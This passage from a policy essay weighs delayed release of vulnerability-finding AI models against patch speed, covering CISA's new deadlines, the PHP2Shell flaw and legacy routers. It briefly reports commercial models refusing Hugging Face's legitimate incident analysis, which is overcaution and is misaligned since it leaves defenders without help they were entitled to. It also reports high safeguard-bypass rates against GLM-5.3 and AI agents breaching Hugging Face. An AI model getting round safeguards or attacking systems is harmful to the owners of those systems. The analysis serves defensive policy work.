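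Landolt and colleagues checked whether errors in their capability estimates could change the decision. For each new model, some delay was best in 80–95% of 150 random variations of the estimates. But the estimates came from five experts simulated by GPT-5.1, and the variations reflected only how much those five disagreed. They don't account for mistakes that all five may share because the same model simulated them.

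The paper's most useful result may be that, of all the inputs, the speed of building and testing patches had the largest effect on the defender's losses and the speed of working backwards from a patch had the smallest. A developer that wants to help defenders could therefore start with patch testing.

### Who has to wait?

The other paper gives attackers their own routes to an equal model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates well-resourced attackers, opportunists who would use only what is easy to get, and the many ordinary defenders outside any early-access programme. Under restriction, each well-resourced attacker or ordinary defender finds a substitute after a random time. If the average wait is $1/\lambda$ years, the extra capability that immediate release would give somebody, measured $t$ years later, is

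$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $q$ is how useful the model is to that person, and $e^{-\lambda t}$ is the chance that they would still have no substitute. Commey assumes that well-resourced attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and ordinary defenders wait 1.43 years. After a year, 39% of those attackers and 50% of those defenders would still be waiting. If the model is equally useful to both, immediate release therefore gives the defenders more. Opportunists have almost no other way to get the capability, so they gain nearly all of it from the release.

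The comparison reverses if defenders find substitutes sooner. In one of Commey's examples, attackers wait an average of five years for a substitute and defenders wait eight months, and immediate release adds 3.7 times as much capability for the attackers.

Commey also calculates the chance that early access leads to protection in time. Selected defenders have to deploy their fixes before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

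$$\Pr(\text{in time}) = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is the attackers' rate, $\tau$ is the delay in years, and $1/\mu$ is the average time defenders need to deploy protection. The next table replaces Commey's assumed wait for attackers with five months, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. The last two rows use the half-lives Cyentia measured and count only installation.

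| How fast defenders deploy | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commey's assumption (half within about 100 days) | 36% | 47% | 51% | 51% |
| Microsoft systems (half within 36 days) | 67% | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| Network equipment (half within 369 days) | 12% | 17% | 21% | 22% |

For network equipment, doubling the delay from six months to twelve raises the chance from 17% to 21%. Halving the deployment time instead would raise it to 31%.

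These probabilities are rough because the formula assumes that attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in any later week. If all attackers had to wait exactly five months for one, a longer delay would give owners time to repair about 94% of Microsoft systems, but still only about 25% of network equipment.

To compare release policies, Commey adds up their effects over time:

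$$\text{Welfare} = \int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,[\,b(t)-H(t)\,]\,dt - I$$

The benefits $b(t)$ include privacy and competition as well as security, and $H(t)$ is the harm from attacks. The one-time loss $I$ arises because nobody can recall weights after publication. With a discount rate $r$ of 0.35, effects a year away count about 70% as much as immediate ones.

Commey compared release policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Immediate release of the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations, not probabilities that each policy is best. Permanent control was best in 8% of combinations with narrower input ranges and in 32% with wider ones.

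The results depended more on the assumed harm from opportunists than on how fast well-resourced attackers find substitutes. Permanent control came out best in only 2.5% of cases when the assumed harm from opportunists was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38% when it was in the highest. People who disagree about release may therefore disagree mainly about how much damage these unskilled attackers would do, which nobody has measured.

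Most of the other inputs are guesses too.

| Input | Landolt and colleagues | Commey |
|---|---|---|
| How fast owners install patches | Industry average of 63 days | Assumed |
| What AI models can do | Estimated by GPT-5.1 from benchmark results | Assumed |
| When attackers get an equal model elsewhere | Left out | Assumed |
| Cost of delaying the model | Chosen from a range | Assumed |
| Damage from attacks | Set to 1 | Assumed |

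In Commey's model, the best delay for defender-first access was 1.72 years, but this was close to the two-year maximum allowed in the calculation, and Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation. Both models help identify what to measure, but neither can determine when an AI model should be released.

### Four positions on release

Anthropic's position in May 2026 was to restrict Mythos-class models until its safeguards were strong enough for general release. This fits the concern about opportunists, since safeguards mainly stop people who can't build or modify a model themselves. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and an attacker could use techniques it did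 not try.

However, a closed model's safeguards don't stop attackers from using an equally capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues write that models with similar abilities to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand seems to have reached a similar view. According to an article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, the alliance's call for organisations to prepare amounts to an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from attackers.

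Some critics also doubt that an early release would have been so harmful. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in autumn 2026 that if Mythos had leaked in April, attacks would have increased but the world would have been "more or less fine". When he wrote this, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible harm, but a wave of critical flaws and reported hacks followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. The first month was too short to show that GLM-5.3 was harmless, and the October flaws don't show that it caused the attacks.

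OpenAI prefers to give powerful models to many defenders after checking who they are. In June 2026 it made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and less restrictive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Each month of a head start does more good if thousands of security teams can use the model than if 50 companies can. But each approved account is another that could be stolen or misused.

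Verification can also fail defenders in an emergency. Commey recounts that after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2 on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, which also kept the evidence private. A verified account might have prevented the refusals, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it before the attack.

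The R Street Institute, a US think tank, favours early broad access because small defenders lose most from delay. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made a similar argument for GLM-5.3, saying that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. A large bank may get early access or hire experts, but a volunteer maintainer may be unable to do either. Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

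Low prices help attackers as much as defenders, and many small organisations lack the staff to install patches they already have. A dentist's office with an old router gains little from a model that finds another flaw in it. The argument is much stronger for maintainers, who can fix the code that others use. A public model with safeguards, such as Fable 5, may meet some of their needs without giving everyone the weights.

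Ee and Kraprayoon, who study AI policy, want defenders to actively distribute fixes during the delay. The table of deployment times supports this, because faster deployment helps equipment that is slow to be patched more than a longer wait does. Faster deployment also benefits people who never get access to the model. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives AI-found flaws, checks them and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. It has not yet published how many repairs resulted.

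Distributing a fix widely also reveals to attackers where the flaw is, so owners have to install it quickly. Most discontinued products won't get a fix at all.

### Rules for ending the delay

A fixed period is the simplest rule. Defenders can plan around a known date, and a developer can't keep extending the delay to favour its partners. The next table shows how many machines owners would have repaired by the end of each period if the patch came out on the first day. The last row covers a developer that instead waits until owners have repaired 75% of the machines in the worked example.

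| Rule | Microsoft systems repaired | Network equipment repaired | Discontinued routers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's two weeks | 24% | 3% | Almost none |
| 63 days, as for Fable 5 | 70% | 11% | Almost none |
| 180 days | 97% | 29% | Almost none |
| 75% of all machines (about 204 days) | 98% | 32% | Almost none |

Z.ai held its model back for two weeks, which was too short for most repairs, but it used the time mainly to test safeguards with selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. A fixed period can't account for slow patches. If maintainers need five months to fix a flaw, holding a model back for 63 days or less won't protect anyone from it.

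A repair threshold would tie the release to actual protection, but it is hard to set. In the worked example, owners repair half of the machines in about 60 days, 75% in about 204 days and 80% in about a year. They never reach 90%, because they never fix 10% of them. A developer that promised to wait for 90% would have to withhold the model forever or exclude the old routers from the count without saying so.

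Nobody can measure what share of the world's machines has been patched. Commey suggests more practical milestones, such as tested patches and fixes for the open-source software that many products depend on. A developer could check those for a list of important programs. It would still need a final release date, because a software maker could otherwise delay the model's release by refusing to patch, while attackers caught up using other models.

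A safeguards test would allow release once outside testers fail to get dangerous help from the model within an agreed amount of effort. Unlike a waiting period, this can protect equipment that is slow to be patched even after the release, because most people still can't use the model to attack it. The protection lasts only until an equally capable model is available without safeguards. The test means much less for open-weight models, because AISI notes that refusal training is often easy to reverse once somebody has the weights. Commey assumes that removable safeguards would still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. That may be optimistic given the high bypass rates for GLM-5.3, but nobody knows how many casual attackers would try to bypass the safeguards.

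Developers could also treat finding, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities separately. They might first give everyone help with writing and testing patches, then let owners search their own code for flaws, and restrict exploit writing for longest. Anthropic's and OpenAI's access tiers already resemble this. For equipment that is slow to be patched, exploit writing is the most important ability to restrict, because many of the flaws are already public and attackers don't need to find new ones.

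The abilities needed to patch and to exploit vulnerabilities overlap. A maintainer may need a working exploit to check that a patch stops it, and an attacker can use a patching tool to locate the flaw. Blocking a model from producing any exploits would therefore slow some repairs. The model's developer can reduce that problem by running the exploit for the maintainer and reporting only whether the patch worked.

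Also, separate treatment protects slow equipment only from attackers who need AI help. It doesn't protect a Modbus controller that accepts commands from anyone, or a discontinued router with an exploit already on the internet. The useful deadline for such equipment is when its owner disconnects or replaces it, whatever the developer decides about the model.

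## Ways to shorten the exposure

A developer can delay releasing a model for only so long, so shortening the exposure depends largely on whether owners can fix their machines faster. In June 2026, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to fix theirs faster in Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04. One reason it gave was that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack (CISA, 2026).

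Under the previous directive, agencies had 14 days to fix a flaw in the KEV catalogue, or six months if it was an older one, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). The new deadline depends on four tests:

- Can outsiders reach the machine over the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can attackers automate the whole attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Does the attack give total control of the software, or only partial control?

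CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for each CVE number, and agencies answer the first themselves. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to a fairly simple rule.

| Tests met | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| Only the KEV catalogue | 14 days |
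| Only internet exposure, or only automation | 60 days |
| Only total control, or none | The next major upgrade or rebuild |

If a flaw must be patched within three days, is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken in. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* quotes CISA's reason: "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor."

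### One flaw under the new rules

PHP is the programming language behind most websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers patched two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). CISA added them to its catalogue on 26 October. The table applies the new rules to both flaws, assuming that a successful attack gives total control.

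| Server | Can attackers automate it? | Before 26 October | After 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the internet | Yes | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| On the internet | No | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Internal only | Yes | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Internal only | No | Next upgrade | 14 days |

The first row matters most for flaws that defenders find with AI. Agencies must fix these flaws within three days even if nobody is known to have exploited them, whereas the old rules for catalogued flaws applied only after an attack.

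Agencies can sometimes get more time to patch a machine by taking it off the internet, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* points out. For the flaws used in an automated PHP attack, this would have extended the deadline from 3 days to 60, but only before CISA listed them.

CISA gave agencies until 29 October to patch PHP (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). Even a much shorter deadline would have come too late for some servers, because attackers first tried to exploit the bug on 17 October, four days before the patch (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

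A flaw in Node.js, another tool for running websites, had the same 9.2 severity score but got a 14-day deadline. *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw* (Rojas, 2026) reports that an attacker has to supply compressed data to a program that unpacks it in a particular way. If CISA applied its new table to servers on the internet, it must have judged that attackers could not reliably automate the attack and would gain only partial control.

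### Do deadlines speed up repair?

Agencies do not have to meet the new deadlines until 7 December 2026, so nobody can measure compliance yet. CISA analysed one large agency in advance and found that about 1% of its vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

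Deferring 60% of the work should free staff for the urgent patches. But the 1% due within three days can still be a lot, since an agency with 200,000 open findings would have 2,000 to fix in that time. That share could grow as AI makes more attacks automatic, because the deadline for an internet-facing flaw that gives total control drops from 14 days to 3 once attackers can automate its use. Beardsley, formerly of CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

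The law firm Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It adds that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws without a patch.

The older directive offers some evidence that deadlines help. Bitsight reported in 2024 that federal agencies were more likely than other organisations to fix catalogued flaws on time, even though they faced no penalties, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes. But CISA also scans agencies' systems and helps them with repairs, which may explain part of the difference.

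Cloud companies that serve the government must follow matching rules from 7 December and can lose their certification after 7 March 2027, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies them. They must also assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. However, a company can avoid the full repair by blocking the attack well enough that the flaw can no longer be exploited automatically or reached from the internet. This protects systems quickly without a rushed patch, but the flaw remains and could be exploited if the block later fails.

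India's limit is much shorter, at 12 hours. CISA's guidance for the most urgent cases allows up to 24 hours to collect evidence and install critical patches, and up to 72 hours to report fully on possible intruders. An organisation with only 12 hours has less time to test the patch, and may destroy traces of a break-in if it restarts a machine before copying its memory.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for flaws found with AI. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the agency advises patching internet-facing systems first and automating updates where possible. A company that updates by default avoids spending days deciding on each patch. It also runs a greater risk of installing a faulty patch, but it can reduce that risk by updating a few machines first.

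There are no good figures for how often rushed patches fail, but the PHP emergency showed how disruptive a quick response can be. Dozens of governments and businesses took websites offline, as did Japanese banks (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). On 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials still knew of no successful attack. Five days later, CISA and security researchers had confirmed some (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). A site that went offline for a day to install the patch therefore lost little compared with the risk, but a week offline would have been hard to justify if the owner could have patched the server on the first day.

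Publicity prompted many owners to patch even though no US deadline applied to them. By 27 October, after six days, more than 10 million of the 42 million PHP services on the internet had the patch, or about 24%. Qualys' customers were somewhat faster in 2025, having closed 32% of catalogued cases after a week. But the PHP count includes small websites with no security staff, and it may miss servers whose supplier backported the fix.

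### Getting patches written and released sooner

The Node.js flaw was in Brotli, a compression component made by Google. According to Rojas, Brotli's developers changed the faulty code in February 2026, but Node.js released the fix only on 21 October. By 26 October, a security company had recorded an attempted attack. A deadline for owners could not have shortened the eight months before Node.js released the fix, but closer tracking of shared components might have.

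Money can help where maintainers lack time. After the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, technology companies began paying for work on OpenSSL, and its developers became much more active. The publicity probably attracted volunteers too, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the money. Paid staff probably also help explain why software makers were faster to fix the flaws Project Zero reported than open-source maintainers were to fix those Anthropic reported, although Project Zero sent far fewer reports.

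AI can write some of the patches. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them (80%). They patched a smaller share, 61%, of the real flaws they found. Newer models should do better, but a patch that stops the known attack may still leave the software vulnerable to a slightly different one.

Automatic tests catch only some of these mistakes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) re-examined AI-written fixes for ordinary software bugs. It found that, of the fixes counted as correct, 7.8% failed tests that the projects' own developers had written. The result comes from older models and does not measure security patches. But at a similar error rate, maintainers who received 100 patches would need to find about eight bad ones.

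AI helps most when patches are easy to check, for example in a project with thorough tests and a maintainer who knows the code. Abandoned projects benefit least, because nobody has the authority to release the patch.

Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, works on the step before this by checking reports and passing them on. If five companies find the same flaw, the maintainer could get one checked report instead of five separate ones. A power company could also learn of a dangerous flaw before the patch is ready and block access to the affected feature.

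Faster checking will do little for overloaded maintainers unless Gold Eagle also supplies tested patches or people to review them. The clearinghouse also creates a central list of unpatched flaws that spies and criminals would want to steal, and each organisation that receives a warning could leak it.

### Spacing and grouping disclosures

Researchers who find flaws can also reduce overload by controlling when they publish them. Suppose they have 300 unpublished flaws with finished patches, and a company's staff can install 100 patches a month. The table compares publishing all 300 at once with publishing 100 at the start of each month.

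| Average time per flaw | All at once | 100 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Secret and unpatched | 0 months | 1 month |
| Public and unpatched | 1.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Total | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |

In this example, spacing out the patches replaces a month of public exposure with a month in which attackers have to find the flaw themselves, but it does not get the flaw repaired any sooner. That is worthwhile if attackers rarely do so, but not if they have a model that finds the same flaws. Spacing also leaves faster companies unprotected for longer, since a company that could install all 300 patches in the first week would have to wait two months for the last hundred.

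Secrecy can also fail. Somebody leaked details of the PHP flaws before the planned disclosure, and the developers then released the patch on the same day as the Node.js fixes. Many website owners had two urgent updates at once, even though both projects had prepared their fixes in private. For open-source software, the finder also has to delay the patch, because publishing the code reveals the flaw.

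Grouping fixes saves work more directly. Microsoft's monthly release for July 2026 covered 622 flaws, according to SANS, yet an administrator can test and install the combined update for each version of Windows in one round. With a monthly release, however, a fix that is ready on a random day waits about 15 days on average. One faulty fix can also lead owners to postpone or undo the whole update, including the fixes that work.

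Delaying the fix for an urgent flaw to group it with others is probably not worth the saving. A maker can release urgent fixes immediately and group the rest, provided that urgent releases stay rare enough for owners to treat them differently.

### Telling the owners

Some owners do not patch because they do not know they have a vulnerable machine. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether a warning helps. Three weeks after Heartbleed became public in 2014, they emailed the operators of a randomly chosen half of the systems they still found vulnerable and waited to email the rest. Over the next eight days, 39.5% of the first group patched, compared with 26.8% of the second.

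The warning raised patching by nearly half among owners who had missed three weeks of worldwide news coverage. In later experiments, Li found that detailed messages sent directly to the operator worked best, though most recipients still did not fix the problem.

In 2023, CISA sent 1,754 warnings about flaws used by ransomware gangs, and owners patched, shielded or disconnected 852 of the systems. Some of them would have done so anyway, so a warning programme can look more effective than it is unless its results are compared with those of similar owners who weren't warned.

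*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin et al., 2019) reports a trial with a Dutch internet provider whose customers had cameras, routers and other devices infected with Mirai, a program that hijacks them for botnets. In the groups that received no warning, between 58% and 74% of the devices became clean without help. Email warnings made no visible difference. But when the provider cut customers off from most of the internet until they dealt with the problem, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days.

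Disconnecting customers works on home users who ignore email, and it needs no cooperation from the device's maker. But restarting a device removes the Mirai malware, while fixing a router flaw may require a patch that does not exist. A provider that disconnects a household over an unfixable flaw has to offer a replacement router, or the household will stay offline.

### Machines that cannot wait for a patch

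Temporary shielding blocks attacks while the flaw remains. During the PHP emergency, CISA advised owners who could not patch immediately to take their systems offline, and said a web firewall might protect some of them for a while. The firewall checks incoming traffic for known attack patterns, so an attacker may get past it by changing the request. Shielding can still be popular where patching is hard. In Bitsight's study, almost a third of the Exchange servers that owners protected late had a workaround instead of the patch.

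Taking a machine off the internet gives stronger protection, because it also blocks attacks that nobody knows about yet. It suits an industrial controller that only a few engineers need to reach, since they can use an encrypted connection instead. This isn't an option for a shop's website, which has to stay public. Even then, an attacker who is already inside the network can still reach a machine that has been taken off the internet.

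Automatic updates remove the need for owners to act, but only if the software's maker keeps supplying patches. PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix for PHP2Shell, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Owners of servers running those versions have to upgrade to a newer one, which may break an old website, or pay somebody to adapt the patch.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act should help with future products. From December 2027, makers of new connected devices will have to provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and install them automatically by default where suitable. The law will not extend support for most routers already in people's homes. A new router that stays in use for ten years may also go without updates for the last five.

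Replacing such equipment is the only lasting fix. In February 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies, through BOD 26-02, to remove edge devices their makers no longer support, with up to 18 months for most of the work. Households are under no such order, and many will not pay to replace a router that still works. An internet provider that owns its customers' routers can replace them itself. At an assumed €50 each, replacing the 1.5 million routers that Kaiser considers vulnerable in Belgium would cost €75 million before postage and support calls.

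### What reaches the long tail

In the earlier worked example, owners fix 70% of machines quickly and 20% slowly, and never fix the other 10%. To show how much the choice of method matters, the next table estimates the share of these machines that attackers could still exploit after each of three measures. The size of each measure is invented.

| Measure | Day 90 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 20% |
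| Owners patch half of the fast machines within 3 days | 33% | 20% |
| Owners shield half of the slow machines within a month | 31% | 15% |
| Owners replace half of the never-fixed machines, evenly over a year | 38% | 15% |

Three-day patching deadlines, and automatic updates for machines that somebody already maintains, help against attackers who strike in the first months after a patch, but hardly help at all after a year. Replacing old equipment does almost nothing in the first three months, so a provider that starts replacing it only when a dangerous flaw appears will be too late for that flaw.

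Shielding helps over both periods if the block lasts a year, which is more plausible for a controller behind a separate network than for a public website with a firewall rule. Warnings fall somewhere in between, since they reached slow owners in the Heartbleed trial but cannot produce a patch for a discontinued device.

The table leaves out faster patch writing because the example starts when the patch comes out. If an open-source flaw would otherwise wait five months for a patch, writing one faster could help owners who update automatically more than any of these measures, but it would not help owners who never install updates.
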